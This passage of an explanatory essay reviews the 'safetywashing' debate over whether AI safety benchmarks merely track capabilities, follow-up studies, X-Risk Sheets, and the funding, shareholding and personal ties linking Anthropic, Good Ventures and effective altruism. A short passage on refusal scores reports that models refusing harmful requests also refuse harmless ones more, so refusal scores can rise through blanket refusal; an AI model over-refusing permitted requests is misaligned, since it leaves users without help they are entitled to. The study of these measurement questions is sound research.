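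The authors also had professional stakes in the result, because they had helped to create several of the benchmarks. The study rated MACHIAVELLI, WMDP and the set of harmful requests used in the jailbreak tests favourably. But it marked down two benchmarks whose creation Hendrycks had also led, ETHICS and ImageNet-A, a set of difficult photographs on which scores had a 97.9% correlation with ordinary accuracy. A possible conflict over funding is harder to weigh. The authors harshly criticised "scalable oversight", research into supervising AI systems whose work people cannot fully check, which they described as popular among effective altruist researchers at Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Labs that do different kinds of safety research often compete for the same grants. Still, the authors released their code, so anyone who suspects a slanted choice of tests can rerun the analysis with others.

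The paper passed peer review for NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences. The NeurIPS abstract is milder than the preprint's and does not use the word "safetywashing", though the title does.

### What a high correlation leaves open

A safety benchmark can correlate with capabilities and still measure something that matters. Infant mortality is lower in rich countries than in poor ones, but governments still have good reason to measure it. A rank correlation also doesn't show how well the best model performs. If five models resist 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50% of attacks, and the more capable ones always do better, the correlation is perfect, but all five are unsafe.

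Ren and colleagues do not deny this. They argue that a developer should not claim credit for safety when its model has only become more capable in general, and that safety researchers should leave such problems to people already working on capabilities. This advice is justified only if the trend continues. adamk and colleagues admit that it may not, since truthfulness followed scale less closely among weaker models than among the stronger ones they tested. They also exclude tests for dangerous levels of ability, because nobody is trying to raise scores on those.

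The commenter shash42 asked where the correlations come from. Newer models tend to be more capable and have had more safety training, so the two could rise together without one causing the other. If companies began removing dangerous knowledge from their best models, WMDP's strongly negative correlation could turn positive without any change to the test. adamk agreed that the correlations do not prove causation and depend on the choice of models. He thought the method worked best among models built with the same mix of techniques.

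Another commenter, nostalgebraist, pointed out that a benchmark is useful for safetywashing only if its scores rise a lot with capabilities. If the weakest model gets 71% and the strongest 73%, the correlation may be perfect, but the difference is too small to be much use in an advertisement. adamk largely accepted the point and said the paper could have explained it better.

The case against scalable oversight has a different weakness. GPQA consists of science questions so hard that people outside the field cannot reliably answer them even with Google, and its creators hoped researchers would use it to test whether a person can get the truth from an AI that knows more than they do. A model's score when it answers the questions alone measures its knowledge of science, which rises with capabilities, and is little evidence of whether a method of supervision works. Ren and colleagues reply that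 current evaluations don't isolate any such safety property and that much of the work amounts to improving question-answering scores. This may be right about particular papers, but one would have to read those papers to establish it.

Researchers can avoid much of the problem by comparing one model's scores before and after applying a safety method, as long as they check that the method has not made the model more capable. Even the Brier score works reasonably well for this. Ren and colleagues prefer benchmarks that separate safety from capability by design, because researchers have ignored such checks before. For example, some early measures of how well models handle blurred or damaged images controlled for general ability, but later researchers moved away from them.

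### What a low correlation leaves open

Ren and colleagues themselves warn that a low correlation with capabilities does not mean a benchmark is any good. A benchmark that scored each model by tossing a coin would also have almost no correlation with capabilities.

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example from R-Judge, a test in which a model reads records of AI agents using software to carry out tasks and picks out the unsafe ones. The share of harmless records that models correctly called harmless had a correlation of only 0.16 with their MMLU scores. The average of their performance on harmless and unsafe records had a correlation of 0.71. On Ren and colleagues' criterion the first measure looks better, yet a model can get full marks on it by calling every record harmless. R-Judge's official score has the opposite fault, since a model that calls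 everything unsafe gets 0.690, higher than five of the 21 real models, all of which could tell the records apart to some extent.

Negative correlations also need careful interpretation. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out that people may judge GPT-5 less safe than GPT-2 because GPT-2 is unable to help design a weapon. Wang and colleagues compared 18 models on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. Llama-3.1-8B scored as the safest but was also among the weakest on science questions. The score they used gives no separate credit for refusing, so a model that tries to do harm and fails can look as safe as one that refuses.

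### Later studies

The largest follow-up supports much of the original result. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept 48 of the benchmarks after dropping those that could not separate the models or gave unreliable rankings. Model rankings on tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with rankings on capabilities tests than with each other, although the correlations for privacy and unsafe behaviour were negative. The results held when the team analysed models released before and after October 2024 separately. Several team members work at Microsoft Research, and others acknowledge funding from sources including Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, OpenAI and Google. None had worked on the 2024 study.

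The two studies reached different results on bias. Ren and colleagues found only weak correlations for the bias tests they chose to highlight, whereas Desai and colleagues found that BBQ's accuracy score has more in common with tests of reasoning than with other tests of bias. In one BBQ question, John and Maria often go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A prejudiced model may answer "John", but so may one that reasons badly. The difference matters in practice because companies often report BBQ accuracy as their only bias result when they release a model.

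Refusal scores did not track capabilities in the same way. Models that refused harmful requests more often also refused harmless ones more often. A company could therefore raise its refusal score without making its model more capable, by making it refuse more requests of all kinds, and a correlation with capabilities would not reveal this.

Desai and colleagues also separated tests marked by another AI model from all the rest. Whether two tests were marked the same way predicted how similar their rankings were far better than whether they measured the same thing. This may explain part of the 2024 pattern, since several of the tests that correlated with capabilities were multiple-choice, like many capabilities tests, while the jailbreak tests were not. It can't explain all of it, because an AI model also marks MT-Bench. Desai and colleagues do not call the safety tests badly made. "Safety"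 may be a collection of properties that need not go together, like the five signs doctors score in newborn babies.

Wang and colleagues warn that small samples can mislead. With seven models, there seemed to be a trade-off between R-Judge and AgentHarm, with a correlation of −0.64. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. About a quarter of random groups of seven drawn from those 18 gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. They ran each model only once and call the whole study exploratory. Ren and colleagues used 26 chat models, which is better than seven, but their figures of 28% and 33% are still rough because the sample is small and many of the models come from the same few families.

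*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) followed the 2024 advice to design tests that do not track capabilities. TruthfulQA rewards a model for being right, whereas MASK compares what a model states with what it appears to believe, so an ignorant model can still be honest. The paper reports that honesty measured this way does not correlate highly with capabilities and that larger models are not necessarily more honest. The benchmark shows that the advice can be followed, but it is not an independent check, because its team came from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, a company that sells data and testing to AI developers, and shared several members with the 2024 group. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on AI agents, also concludes that capabilities and safety are only partly correlated. It reports that training aimed at safe behaviour reduced agents'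 weaknesses far more than would be expected from general improvement.

### The claim about alignment theory

Ren and colleagues go further in their conclusion and call alignment theory "a counterproductive paradigm for guiding ML safety research". They use the term for multi-step reasoning from ideas about advanced AI to conclusions about what researchers should work on now. Much of the thinking that persuaded people in EA to worry about AI is of this kind.

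"Safetywashing" has weaker evidence for this claim than for its claims about benchmarks. For most research areas, it lists arguments for and against working on the area, under headings that call the arguments dubious, and reports the correlations. Hendrycks wrote these passages. Some of the arguments come from well-known alignment researchers, and one comes from the FAQ of a Reddit forum. Nobody had asked the theorists beforehand which benchmarks would correlate with capabilities, so there were no predictions to check. Many of their arguments are also about whether a system much more intelligent than people would keep the goals its makers intended, which a comparison of 2024 chat models can hardly settle.

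Hendrycks's earlier work counts against the strong version of the claim. In 2022 Hendrycks and Mazeika argued, largely from general principles, that training models to satisfy users would make them more capable, and that work on truthfulness would do the same because truthfulness includes accuracy. The 2024 data confirmed both predictions. Their arguments were short, though, and adamk and colleagues say they object only to long chains of reasoning about how deep learning behaves. They also credit theorists with the useful idea of corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down. The 2024 study supports the narrower conclusion that researchers should measure how closely a benchmark follows capabilities before choosing it, because verbal arguments were equally convincing for benchmarks that did and benchmarks that did not.

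### X-Risk Sheets

Hendrycks had already proposed another way to expose weak claims. In 2022, he and Mazeika published the X-Risk Sheet, a 15-item questionnaire for authors who say their paper reduces existential risk.

The first eight items cover how the work would help. Authors state which dangers it addresses and describe a future where it might prevent a sudden, large loss of life. They also tick a box if the method would reduce performance so much that competing companies would be tempted to drop it. The next six items cover capabilities. Authors explain why the work improves safety more than general ability, name a way it could speed up dangerous AI, and tick boxes if it advances ordinary goals such as reasoning or planning. The last item is for doubts and clarifications.

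Hendrycks and Mazeika filled in sheets for five papers as examples. One paper concerned adversarial training, which makes image classifiers harder to fool by training them on deliberately misleading pictures. In its sheet, they acknowledged that the method lowers accuracy on normal pictures and raises costs, so most real systems don't use it. They also mentioned other research in which similar training improved language models. An author might well leave these details out of an abstract.

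When Hendrycks recommended the sheets in the comments on Scholl's post about safetywashing, a user called Bird Concept replied that they would probably make the problem worse. The user compared them to the ethics forms in undergraduate psychology, which most students hurriedly bent to fit whatever they already planned to do. Bird Concept quoted the sheet from a new paper by Hendrycks's group on using AI for forecasting, which said that better forecasts could help political leaders cope with the turbulence AI creates. The user argued that almost any AI paper can claim to reduce existential risk at that level of abstraction. Bird Concept had spent about two years building a forecasting platform for AI questions and had stopped because the work did not seem to matter for alignment. The user also argued that if the sheets became common, researchers would feel pressure to write about safety even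 when they had nothing to say about it.

A commenter who worked for Hendrycks agreed that people would exploit the sheets but thought blog posts, private conversations and vague language were already easier to exploit. Without a sheet, the forecasting researchers could still have told funders that their work was relevant to safety, and Bird Concept would have had no written claim to attack. The commenter wanted sheets to be required by AI safety funders and for papers that already claim to be about AI safety, but not by every conference.

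This reply works if somebody reads the sheets critically. If nobody does, Bird Concept is probably right, and a requirement from funders would apply to the people who most want their work to sound relevant. Ren and colleagues, who included both of the sheet's inventors, later concluded that researchers easily ignore norms about how to use a benchmark. An X-Risk Sheet also depends on a norm. A measured correlation is harder to slant than a written answer, although, as shash42 noted, authors could lower it by testing more models that have had extra safety training.

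## Who funds, owns and is related to whom

Researchers can measure whether a safety benchmark tracks capabilities, but they can't test a grantmaker's judgment the same way. Anyone who suspects a conflict of interest has to start with who pays whom, who owns shares and who is married to whom. Much of this is on record for Anthropic and those connected to it. The strongest source is Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale, because US law makes the company and its directors liable for false statements in it. Other claims rely on a magazine's estimate, an interested party's word or one person's spreadsheet.

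### Grants

Good Ventures, which Moskovitz and Tuna set up in 2011, pays for most of the grants Coefficient Giving recommends. Good Ventures reported $10.1 billion in assets in its latest available tax filing, according to Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted*. A comparison in Transformer implies that Coefficient Giving has given away about $4 billion across all causes in its history.

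Coefficient Giving's public archive lists two awards to the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, worth $3.7 million in total. Tarbell says that Coefficient Giving supplied most of its funding as of 2025 and that donors have no control over its reporting. Tarbell publishes Transformer, so one of the fuller accounts of the links between EA and Anthropic comes from a publication that Coefficient Giving helps fund.

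Nobody publishes an audited total for AI safety funding. The best available estimate of Good Ventures' share comes from Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, who wrote in December 2024 that it provided more than half of philanthropic funding for the field. Todd was well placed to judge because he had just helped choose grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, another AI safety donor. His estimate excludes government spending and AI companies' spending on their own safety teams. If those sources together spent as much as philanthropists, a 55% share of philanthropic funding would be about 27% of the total. The estimate also predates the new donors who arrived in 2025 and 2026.

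Coefficient Giving now invites donations from anyone who plans to give more than $250,000 a year. It told Transformer that it had raised over $300 million from other donors in the last few years, for global health and wellbeing rather than AI. Longview Philanthropy, the Astralis Foundation and the Effective Institutions Project also advise rich people who want to fund AI safety.

The grant that critics cite most often went to OpenAI. In March 2017, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) announced $30 million over three years for OpenAI, which was still purely a nonprofit. Open Philanthropy wrote on the grant page that it expected most of the benefit to come from a partnership with OpenAI rather than from the money, and that Holden Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board as part of the deal.

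Open Philanthropy also listed the personal relationships on the same page. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both researchers at OpenAI, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela, who joined OpenAI the following year. The page is unusually good evidence of these ties because Open Philanthropy had the most reason to leave them out. Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021, the year his wife, his brother-in-law and five colleagues founded Anthropic.

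### Early stakes in Anthropic

Like Moskovitz and Bankman-Fried, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn was a large donor to the movement who invested early in Anthropic. He led the company's first large funding round, which raised $124 million in May 2021 and included Moskovitz.

Moskovitz no longer owns his shares personally. Forbes, whose findings Protos summarises, reported that he and Tuna moved an Anthropic stake into a nonprofit vehicle in early 2025, without naming the vehicle. Forbes estimated the stake at $500 million in November 2025 and later put an upper limit on it of 0.8% of the company. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026, so at that limit the stake was worth

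0.008 × $965 billion = $7.72 billion.

The earlier estimate of $500 million implies a much smaller holding, about 0.27% of Anthropic at the $183 billion valuation from its last full funding round before November 2025. The same percentage of $965 billion is about $2.6 billion. The shares were therefore worth between $2.6 billion and $7.7 billion in May, depending on which Forbes figure is more accurate. The upper limit would be $10.4 billion at Anthropic's market value of about $1.3 trillion after its first day of trading. That is probably too high, because Anthropic has issued many new shares and an unchanged holding is now a smaller percentage of the company.

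People also dispute where the shares went. Moskovitz has said that they are "entirely in our foundation — no personal benefit". Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, wrote that the shares did not literally go to his organisation. Both statements can be true, because Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving are separate bodies. If Moskovitz meant Good Ventures, a higher Anthropic share price gives it more to spend on grants that Coefficient Giving recommends. Good Ventures' tax filing does not settle the matter, because it names hundreds of public companies but groups private investments into general categories, and Anthropic was private at the time.

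Much of the public attention to this stake came from a September 2026 post on X by Kevin Bass, a Substack writer, which drew nearly five million views. Bass claimed that Anthropic promotes fear of AI to raise the value of Moskovitz's shares, which then help pay for METR, the evaluator that examines Anthropic's models. Protos repeated the claim but said it had not evaluated whether it was true. Moskovitz's ownership of the shares is partly documented, but the purpose Bass alleges is undocumented and could not be established from the chain of payments.

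The size of Tallinn's stake is harder to determine. *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever* names him among the company's earliest investors who could profit from the listing. But a US prospectus has to list only directors, senior executives, sellers and holders of more than 5% of a class of voting shares. An investor with 1% who sells nothing need not appear, so a missing name is little evidence that someone has no stake.

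Bankman-Fried's company FTX put about $500 million into Anthropic. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, a page for investors, puts the stake at roughly 8% and reports that FTX's bankruptcy administrators sold it in 2024 for $884 million. That figure seems incomplete, because press reports from March 2024 gave it as the price of about two-thirds of the stake. The administrators sold the rest a few months later for about $450 million. The proceeds went to the bankruptcy estate, which owed money to FTX's customers. Neither Bankman-Fried nor any EA charity holds those shares today.

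### The flotation

In February 2026, before its shares were publicly traded, Anthropic offered to let current and former employees sell up to $6 billion of shares, Transformer reported. The offer opened less than two weeks after a funding round that valued the company at $380 billion. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, one of several articles on the prospectus with that title, dates an employee share sale to April 2026, at $25.90 a share. That price fits the February valuation, so the two accounts probably describe the same sale. Anyone who sold then received less than a third of the price investors paid in November.

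Anthropic filed its prospectus on 26 October and set its IPO price at $83 a share on 18 November. The company sold 956 million shares and the seven founders sold more than 23 million, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Together with a private sale of $26 billion in shares to companies including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, these sales came to more than $107 billion. On the first day of trading the price rose to $115 and closed at $97.17. At that closing price, The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* gives a market value of about $1.3 trillion, or $1.8 trillion counting shares that employees and others have a right to receive.

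Each Anthropic founder sold 3,378,378 shares in the offering for about $280 million. Each still holds between 237 million and 241 million shares, according to Financial Express, which cites the prospectus. That is about 3.2% of the Class A shares, which the public can buy. Anthropic also has many non-voting shares, so each founder owns close to 1.8% of all shares outstanding, the figure Forbes estimated early in the year.

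### The founders' pledge

According to *Effective Altruism's big payday* (Stock, 2026), Dario Amodei wrote in January 2026 that each of Anthropic's founders had pledged to give away 80% of their personal wealth. Mint's *Anthropic's Wall Street debut* describes the pledge as 80% of their "personal equity". The two descriptions could cover different amounts, since wealth includes cash from shares already sold and equity may not. The difference is small for now, as including the cash from the November sale would add about $1.6 billion to the total.

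The founders kept 1,673,460,594 shares between them after the flotation. The pledge is worth 80% of the market value of those shares.

| Date | Basis | Founders' combined holding | 80% of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | 1.8% each, company worth $380 billion | about $48 billion | about $38 billion |
| 18 November 2026 | $83 a share | $138.9 billion | $111.1 billion |
| 19 November 2026 | $97.17 a share | $162.6 billion | $130.1 billion |

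The pledge was worth about $130 billion at the end of the first day, or $18.6 billion for each founder. Its value had more than tripled in nine months and was roughly thirteen times the reported assets of Good Ventures. Each $1 change in the share price changes the pledge's value by about $1.3 billion.

These figures are somewhat uncertain. They include stock options, which cost money to exercise, and stock units that turn into shares later, though together these make up only about 1% of each founder's total. Daniela Amodei's figure includes her husband's options and stock units, and he may not be bound by her pledge. A Reuters calculation in Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) put the founders' combined stake at nearly $150 billion at the offer price, about $9 billion more than the value of the holdings in the prospectus, even before the founders'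 sale. The pledge is also only a promise, and as the founders have publicly described it, it specifies a proportion but no date or recipient.

Employees have also made pledges, which Amodei valued in the billions. Shultz (2026), in *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, adds that Anthropic explicitly encourages new hires to commit part of their equity to charity, and that the company has announced a public benefit fund that will commit some of its shares to charities and "specific populations". Stock cites one former employee's memory of an interview in which he was asked whether he would commit two-thirds of his equity to charity. He said yes, unsure whether the job depended on it, and later resigned before he received any shares.

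It is unknown how much of this money will reach AI safety groups. Karnofsky has written on LessWrong that many Anthropic employees are "socially integrated into the AI safety community" and could become a major source of donations to the kind of nonprofit that might review the company. People in EA have been planning for the money since at least December 2025, when Jeff Kaufman, a director at the biosecurity group SecureBio, argued that if large donations are coming, a dollar does more good if given before they arrive. Sam Anschell of Coefficient Giving advised organisations to prepare for more press attention.

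### Who controls Anthropic

The founders would keep control of Anthropic even after giving away their shares. Before the flotation, Anthropic issued a single share, called Class F, to a company that the seven founders own. This share has 50.1% of the votes on ordinary shareholder matters, however many other shares exist. Each remaining founder has one vote on how to use it, according to Financial Express.

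A charity can also own donated Anthropic stock while the chief executive decides how to vote it. Dario Amodei has irrevocable permission to vote 4,621,120 shares that belong to donor-advised funds, which are accounts at a charity from which the donor recommends grants over time. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, describes the shares as belonging to two charities. They are a tiny part of the company, but were worth about $449 million at the close of the first day of trading.

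Another class of shares gives employees votes on a few special matters. The blogger thezvi, who read the whole filing, reports in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that these votes are almost entirely proportional to the shares each employee has pledged to charity. The company's public benefit fund will hold non-voting shares.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a check on Anthropic's founders. Its special share lets the trustees, whom Anthropic describes as "financially disinterested", elect and remove a majority of the board. thezvi concluded from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that it will run the company only once enough founders have left.

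Directors the trustees choose can own shares. Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, joined the board in April 2026 as the trust's nominee. A company that he and his wife own bought Anthropic stock for $9,999,614, which Anthropic disclosed among its dealings with insiders. After a ten-for-one split, it amounts to 169,770 shares, worth about $16.5 million at the close of the first day of trading. Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix and Anthropic's lead independent director, set up a donor-advised fund that expressed non-binding interest in buying up to $300 million of shares in the flotation. None of this is irregular, since listed companies normally pay directors partly in stock and many investors prefer directors who own some.

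### The trustees

Anthropic named the first five trustees in September 2023:

- Paul Christiano, the former adviser to Open Philanthropy and housemate of Karnofsky, who ran an alignment research group.
- Zach Robinson, a former chief of staff at Open Philanthropy, who went on to head the Centre for Effective Altruism.
- Neil Buddy Shah, a former managing director of GiveWell, who heads the Clinton Health Access Initiative.
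- Kanika Bahl, who runs Evidence Action, a charity that GiveWell has long supported with grants.
- Jason Matheny, the head of the think tank RAND.

Matheny and Christiano soon left, and in the spring of 2025 Robinson, Shah and Bahl were the only trustees. All three either worked for an EA organisation, had worked for one, or ran a charity that received money on an EA organisation's recommendation. Shah and Bahl came from the movement's global health wing and had no background in AI.

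Accounts that list the trust's 2025 membership as current are out of date. Anthropic appointed Richard Fontaine, a national security specialist, in June 2025 and has also announced the appointment of Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the US Federal Reserve. Neither came from EA. Shah remained, and by the time of the prospectus he chaired the trust for a fixed annual fee, Financial Express reports. thezvi thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. This criticism concerns a lack of expertise in AI risk, whereas critics who worry about capture by EA think the trust's ties to people who fear that risk are too close.

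### Family, housemates and colleagues

Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell and Open Philanthropy and married Daniela Amodei in 2017, links nearly all of these institutions. He joined Anthropic in January 2025, which Mathews and Goldman (2025) reported in Fortune the following month. Anthropic had not announced the appointment. A spokesperson confirmed it after Karnofsky updated his LinkedIn profile, and said he was a member of the technical staff who would help with safety strategy. Accounts of the move often omit that he had left Open Philanthropy in 2024 for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. At Anthropic he led the work on the latest version of the Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards the company ties to dangerous capabilities.

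Dario Amodei's connection to EA predates both Anthropic and OpenAI. Shultz, who thinks EA's influence on Anthropic is harmful, relies on a New York Times investigation that traced Amodei's involvement with GiveWell to 2008 and reported that other future Anthropic founders took a strong interest in EA while living together in San Francisco. Amodei, fellow founder Jack Clark and early employee Amanda Askell all signed the Giving What We Can pledge to give 10% of their income, which reflects something about their values but does not make them members of any group. Askell was formerly married to William MacAskill, who co-founded Giving What We Can.

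Carlsmith left the grantmaker to work at Anthropic, but Luke Muehlhauser held positions at both at the same time. Until May 2024, he worked on AI governance grants at Open Philanthropy while sitting on Anthropic's board, so he helped decide which AI policy groups received money while owing a legal duty to an AI company. He left the board to focus on his work at Open Philanthropy, and the trust chose his successor.

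These ties are those of prominent people, and a list of them can mislead, since anyone who searches a small field for connections will find some. Transformer offers a rough comparison between Anthropic and its competitors. Nearly 30 Anthropic employees, three of them recruiters, registered for an EA conference in San Francisco in early 2026. That was more than twice the number from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence group combined, although some of those companies are far larger. They were still a very small share of Anthropic's staff, which had grown to about 5,300 by September.

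Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, estimates that about 55% of EA's safety people, weighted by talent, work at Anthropic. He said he had made spreadsheets over several years and checked the estimate with a number of other people. When he counted full-time staff at organisations that work on safety, he got a figure well above half, but he thought this method counted too many people.

Anthropic's share of the field depends a good deal on how people are weighted. Suppose that a field has 100 people and 30 of them work at Anthropic. By headcount, Anthropic's share is 30%. If someone judges that each of the 30 contributes three times as much as a person elsewhere, the weighted share is 90 out of 160, or 56%. No one could tell from the data whether that judgment or an equal weighting was right. The share also depends on who counts as "EA", because many safety researchers at Anthropic would not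 use the word about themselves.

Another participant in the discussion doubted the estimate, especially if it was meant to include people in non-technical roles, such as policy researchers and grantmakers. Relatively few of them work at Anthropic, so including them would lower the figure. The participant also thought that the company's leaders, whatever their social ties, hold very different views from most people in EA who work on AI safety. Habryka has a stake too, as a persistent critic of Anthropic whose organisation lost the funding it used to receive through Open Philanthropy. His figure is an informed guess by someone who knows the field well, and there is no independent count to check it against.

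## How funding can bend a debate without instructions

Public records show many of the ties around Anthropic, but nobody has produced a message in which a donor tells a grantee what to conclude. Most critics do not expect to find one. They think money can change the prevailing beliefs in a field even when everyone in it speaks honestly.

### Four routes

Donors can shift the balance of opinion in a field by choosing whom to fund, even if no researcher changes their mind. Suppose that 50 of 100 researchers think Anthropic makes AI safer and the other 50 think it makes things worse. A donor funds 60% of the company's supporters and 30% of its critics, and the rest leave for other work. The field now has 30 supporters and 15 critics, so two-thirds of it supports the company. If the field grows back to 100 in those proportions and the donor funds the same percentages again, supporters will make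 up four-fifths of it.

The donor may sincerely think that the supporters do better work. Experts with no stake could check this by grading all the applications without knowing which ones got money. If they graded the rejected critics as highly as the successful supporters, quality would not explain the gap in funding. If the donor sold its shares and then began to fund critics, that would be stronger evidence of a financial motive. But a sincere donor with no shares could produce the same imbalance in the field.

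Grantees may also avoid offending a donor. A researcher who needs a renewal next year might cut a sentence or pick a safer topic without anyone asking. If the grant has no such effect, grantees should give the same opinions in an anonymous survey as in public, and the same opinions after the grant ends as during it.

Hiring and promotion can have a similar effect. People who already like an organisation are more likely to apply to it, and managers tend to promote those whose judgment they share. An investigator would need to know what applicants believed when they applied. If Anthropic's safety staff trusted the company before they joined, the job did not change their minds, though hiring may still have kept sceptics out.

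Finally, newcomers may absorb the views of the people around them. This feels like learning, and some of it is. Researchers could test for this influence by following people who narrowly won a place on a fellowship and people who narrowly missed one, since the two groups start out much alike. If their views later diverged, the fellowship probably caused the difference. Researchers could also show the fellowship's arguments to outsiders. If the arguments convince only people who live and work among believers, social influence is probably part of the reason.

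No published study of AI safety seems to have done any of this. Medicine has much better data, though on a cruder form of influence.

### What medicine has measured

Cochrane, an international organisation that pools medical research, publishes the standard summary of the evidence. The latest edition, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), combined 75 papers that compared studies of drugs and medical devices by who had paid for them. Studies with industry sponsors were 1.27 times as likely to report that the sponsor's product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. So if 50 in 100 independent studies found that a drug worked, about 64 in 100 sponsored ones would. The conclusions of sponsored papers were also 0.83 times as likely to agree with the papers' own results. The data on harms were too limited to show a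 difference either way.

Sponsored studies were no worse at randomly assigning patients to treatments or keeping track of patients, and they were better at blinding (hiding who received which treatment). A reader who checked a sponsored trial for the usual faults would therefore often find none. Lundh and colleagues rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for results and low for conclusions.

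Comparisons like these have a weakness, because companies may pay for trials of drugs that they have good reason to think will work. This is the medical version of funding what one sincerely believes in. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) got around this by comparing trials that tested the same drugs against each other but had different funders. Wyeth, which made the antidepressant Effexor, paid for 14 trials of it against Eli Lilly's Prozac, and Effexor did better in 12 of them. It did better in one of three trials with other funding.

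In trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics, a drug looked 49% more effective when its maker was involved than when it was tested against the same competitors without its maker's involvement. Most of the difference arose because companies' trials were more likely to be published when their own drug did well. The gap shrank after 2005, when leading medical journals began to require researchers to register trials in advance. Oostrom also found that companies do test better drugs, as the innocent explanation predicts, and that they choose weaker drugs to compare them with.

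Other estimates are smaller. *Association Between Commercial Funding and Estimated Intervention Effects in Randomized Trials*, by Nejstgaard, Clayton and colleagues, uses data on 4,936 trials, grouped so that similar ones can be compared. Its preliminary ratio for commercial funding is 0.90. If independent trials found that a treatment cut the odds of a bad outcome by 20%, commercially funded trials would find a cut of about 28%.

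Researchers without industry money can exaggerate too. In animal studies of statins, the cholesterol drugs, independent researchers reported larger benefits than industry-funded ones, according to *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies*. One plausible reason is that a company about to pay for human trials wants to know whether the drug works, while an academic wants a publishable result. Even so, 18 of 19 industry-funded papers drew favourable conclusions, compared with 21 of 28 independent ones. Roig-Loscertales (2026), in *Is there a funding bias in biomedical research?*, argues from a case study that researchers should drop the notion of funding bias because nobody can assume that an industry-funded study gives different results. He is right about any single study, but the Cochrane review and Oostrom's comparison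 still show a difference on average.

Much of this does not apply to AI safety. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* explains that medical researchers can measure the effect of funding because most trial reports name their funders and trials within a specialty are often similar enough to compare. AI safety has no such body of comparable studies. A drug company wants its drug to do well, whereas a donor with Anthropic shares might gain or lose from alarm about AI. Drug companies also often design the trials, employ the analysts and hold the data. A foundation that makes a grant and reads a report a year later has much less control, so the closest counterpart to a sponsored drug trial is an AI company testing its own model.

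In medicine, sponsors influenced research mainly through the choice of what to compare and what to publish, and the usual quality checks missed it. The same choices are worth checking in AI safety research, where a report could be entirely true and still not ask the awkward question. But the 27% and 49% figures from medicine can't be applied there.

### What Good Ventures stopped funding

In 2024 Good Ventures decided to leave a handful of smaller causes, which made up less than 5% of its yearly giving, and to stop expanding into new ones by default. This is the best-known example of a donor's choice changing the field, though it had little to do with AI companies. Alexander Berger announced the decision on the EA Forum and apologised to the grantees affected. He said Good Ventures would not fund work on whether digital minds could matter morally, a topic his staff had wanted to explore.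 Commenters said it would also not fund wild animal welfare or work on invertebrates such as farmed shrimp.

Moskovitz joined the discussion. The notes to the podcast episode *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures* explain that his comments appear as anonymous because he has since deleted his account, but the context identifies several of them. He wrote that every cause used up some of his energy as well as his money, and that nobody had yet convinced him to spend it on insects rather than on chickens, cows or pigs. Habryka described the decision more harshly, saying that Good Ventures had blacklisted certain ideas and associations, so that an organisation connected with them could not get money even for unrelated work.

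Neither account suggests that Good Ventures was protecting Anthropic. Work on shrimp welfare doesn't threaten an AI company. Research on digital minds might, since a finding that AI systems can suffer would be expensive for anyone who sells them, but Good Ventures became open to funding that research again in October 2025, when Anthropic shares were worth far more than in 2024. Personal conviction and worry about reputation fit the pattern better than the shareholding does.

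The episode also showed how much depended on one couple. Berger himself called such heavy reliance on one funder a structural risk, especially in work on global catastrophes. He said more donors would make the field's income steadier and spare Good Ventures some of the time and energy it takes to be so much larger than every other funder. Habryka replied that his own attempts to bring in other donors had met with refusals and discouragement from Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient Giving was then called. A commenter doubted that these projects would have helped much, since they had mainly been giving away the money of an existing donor, Jaan Tallinn. Moskovitz regretted the lost time and accepted much of the responsibility.

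### What Open Philanthropy would not fund

Later in 2024 the EA writer Michael Dickens argued that Open Philanthropy was reluctant to do anything to stop companies from speeding up dangerous AI, or to fund people who tried. He pointed to Moskovitz's investment in Anthropic and to friendships between senior people at the two organisations, and thought the friendships might matter more than the money.

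Habryka agreed that Open Philanthropy was turning good people away, but he blamed politics and public relations. As far as he could tell, it would not fund policy work even slightly to the right of centre, because Moskovitz was active in the Democratic Party. Another critic said that Open Philanthropy had tried to hold back people who wanted to explain the danger of AI bluntly to policymakers. The critic guessed that it thought them too inexperienced, and conceded that few people understood both AI risk and Washington. A more sceptical commenter thought the explanation was a small field with few good projects and a funder with only two technical grantmakers, rather than a blacklist.

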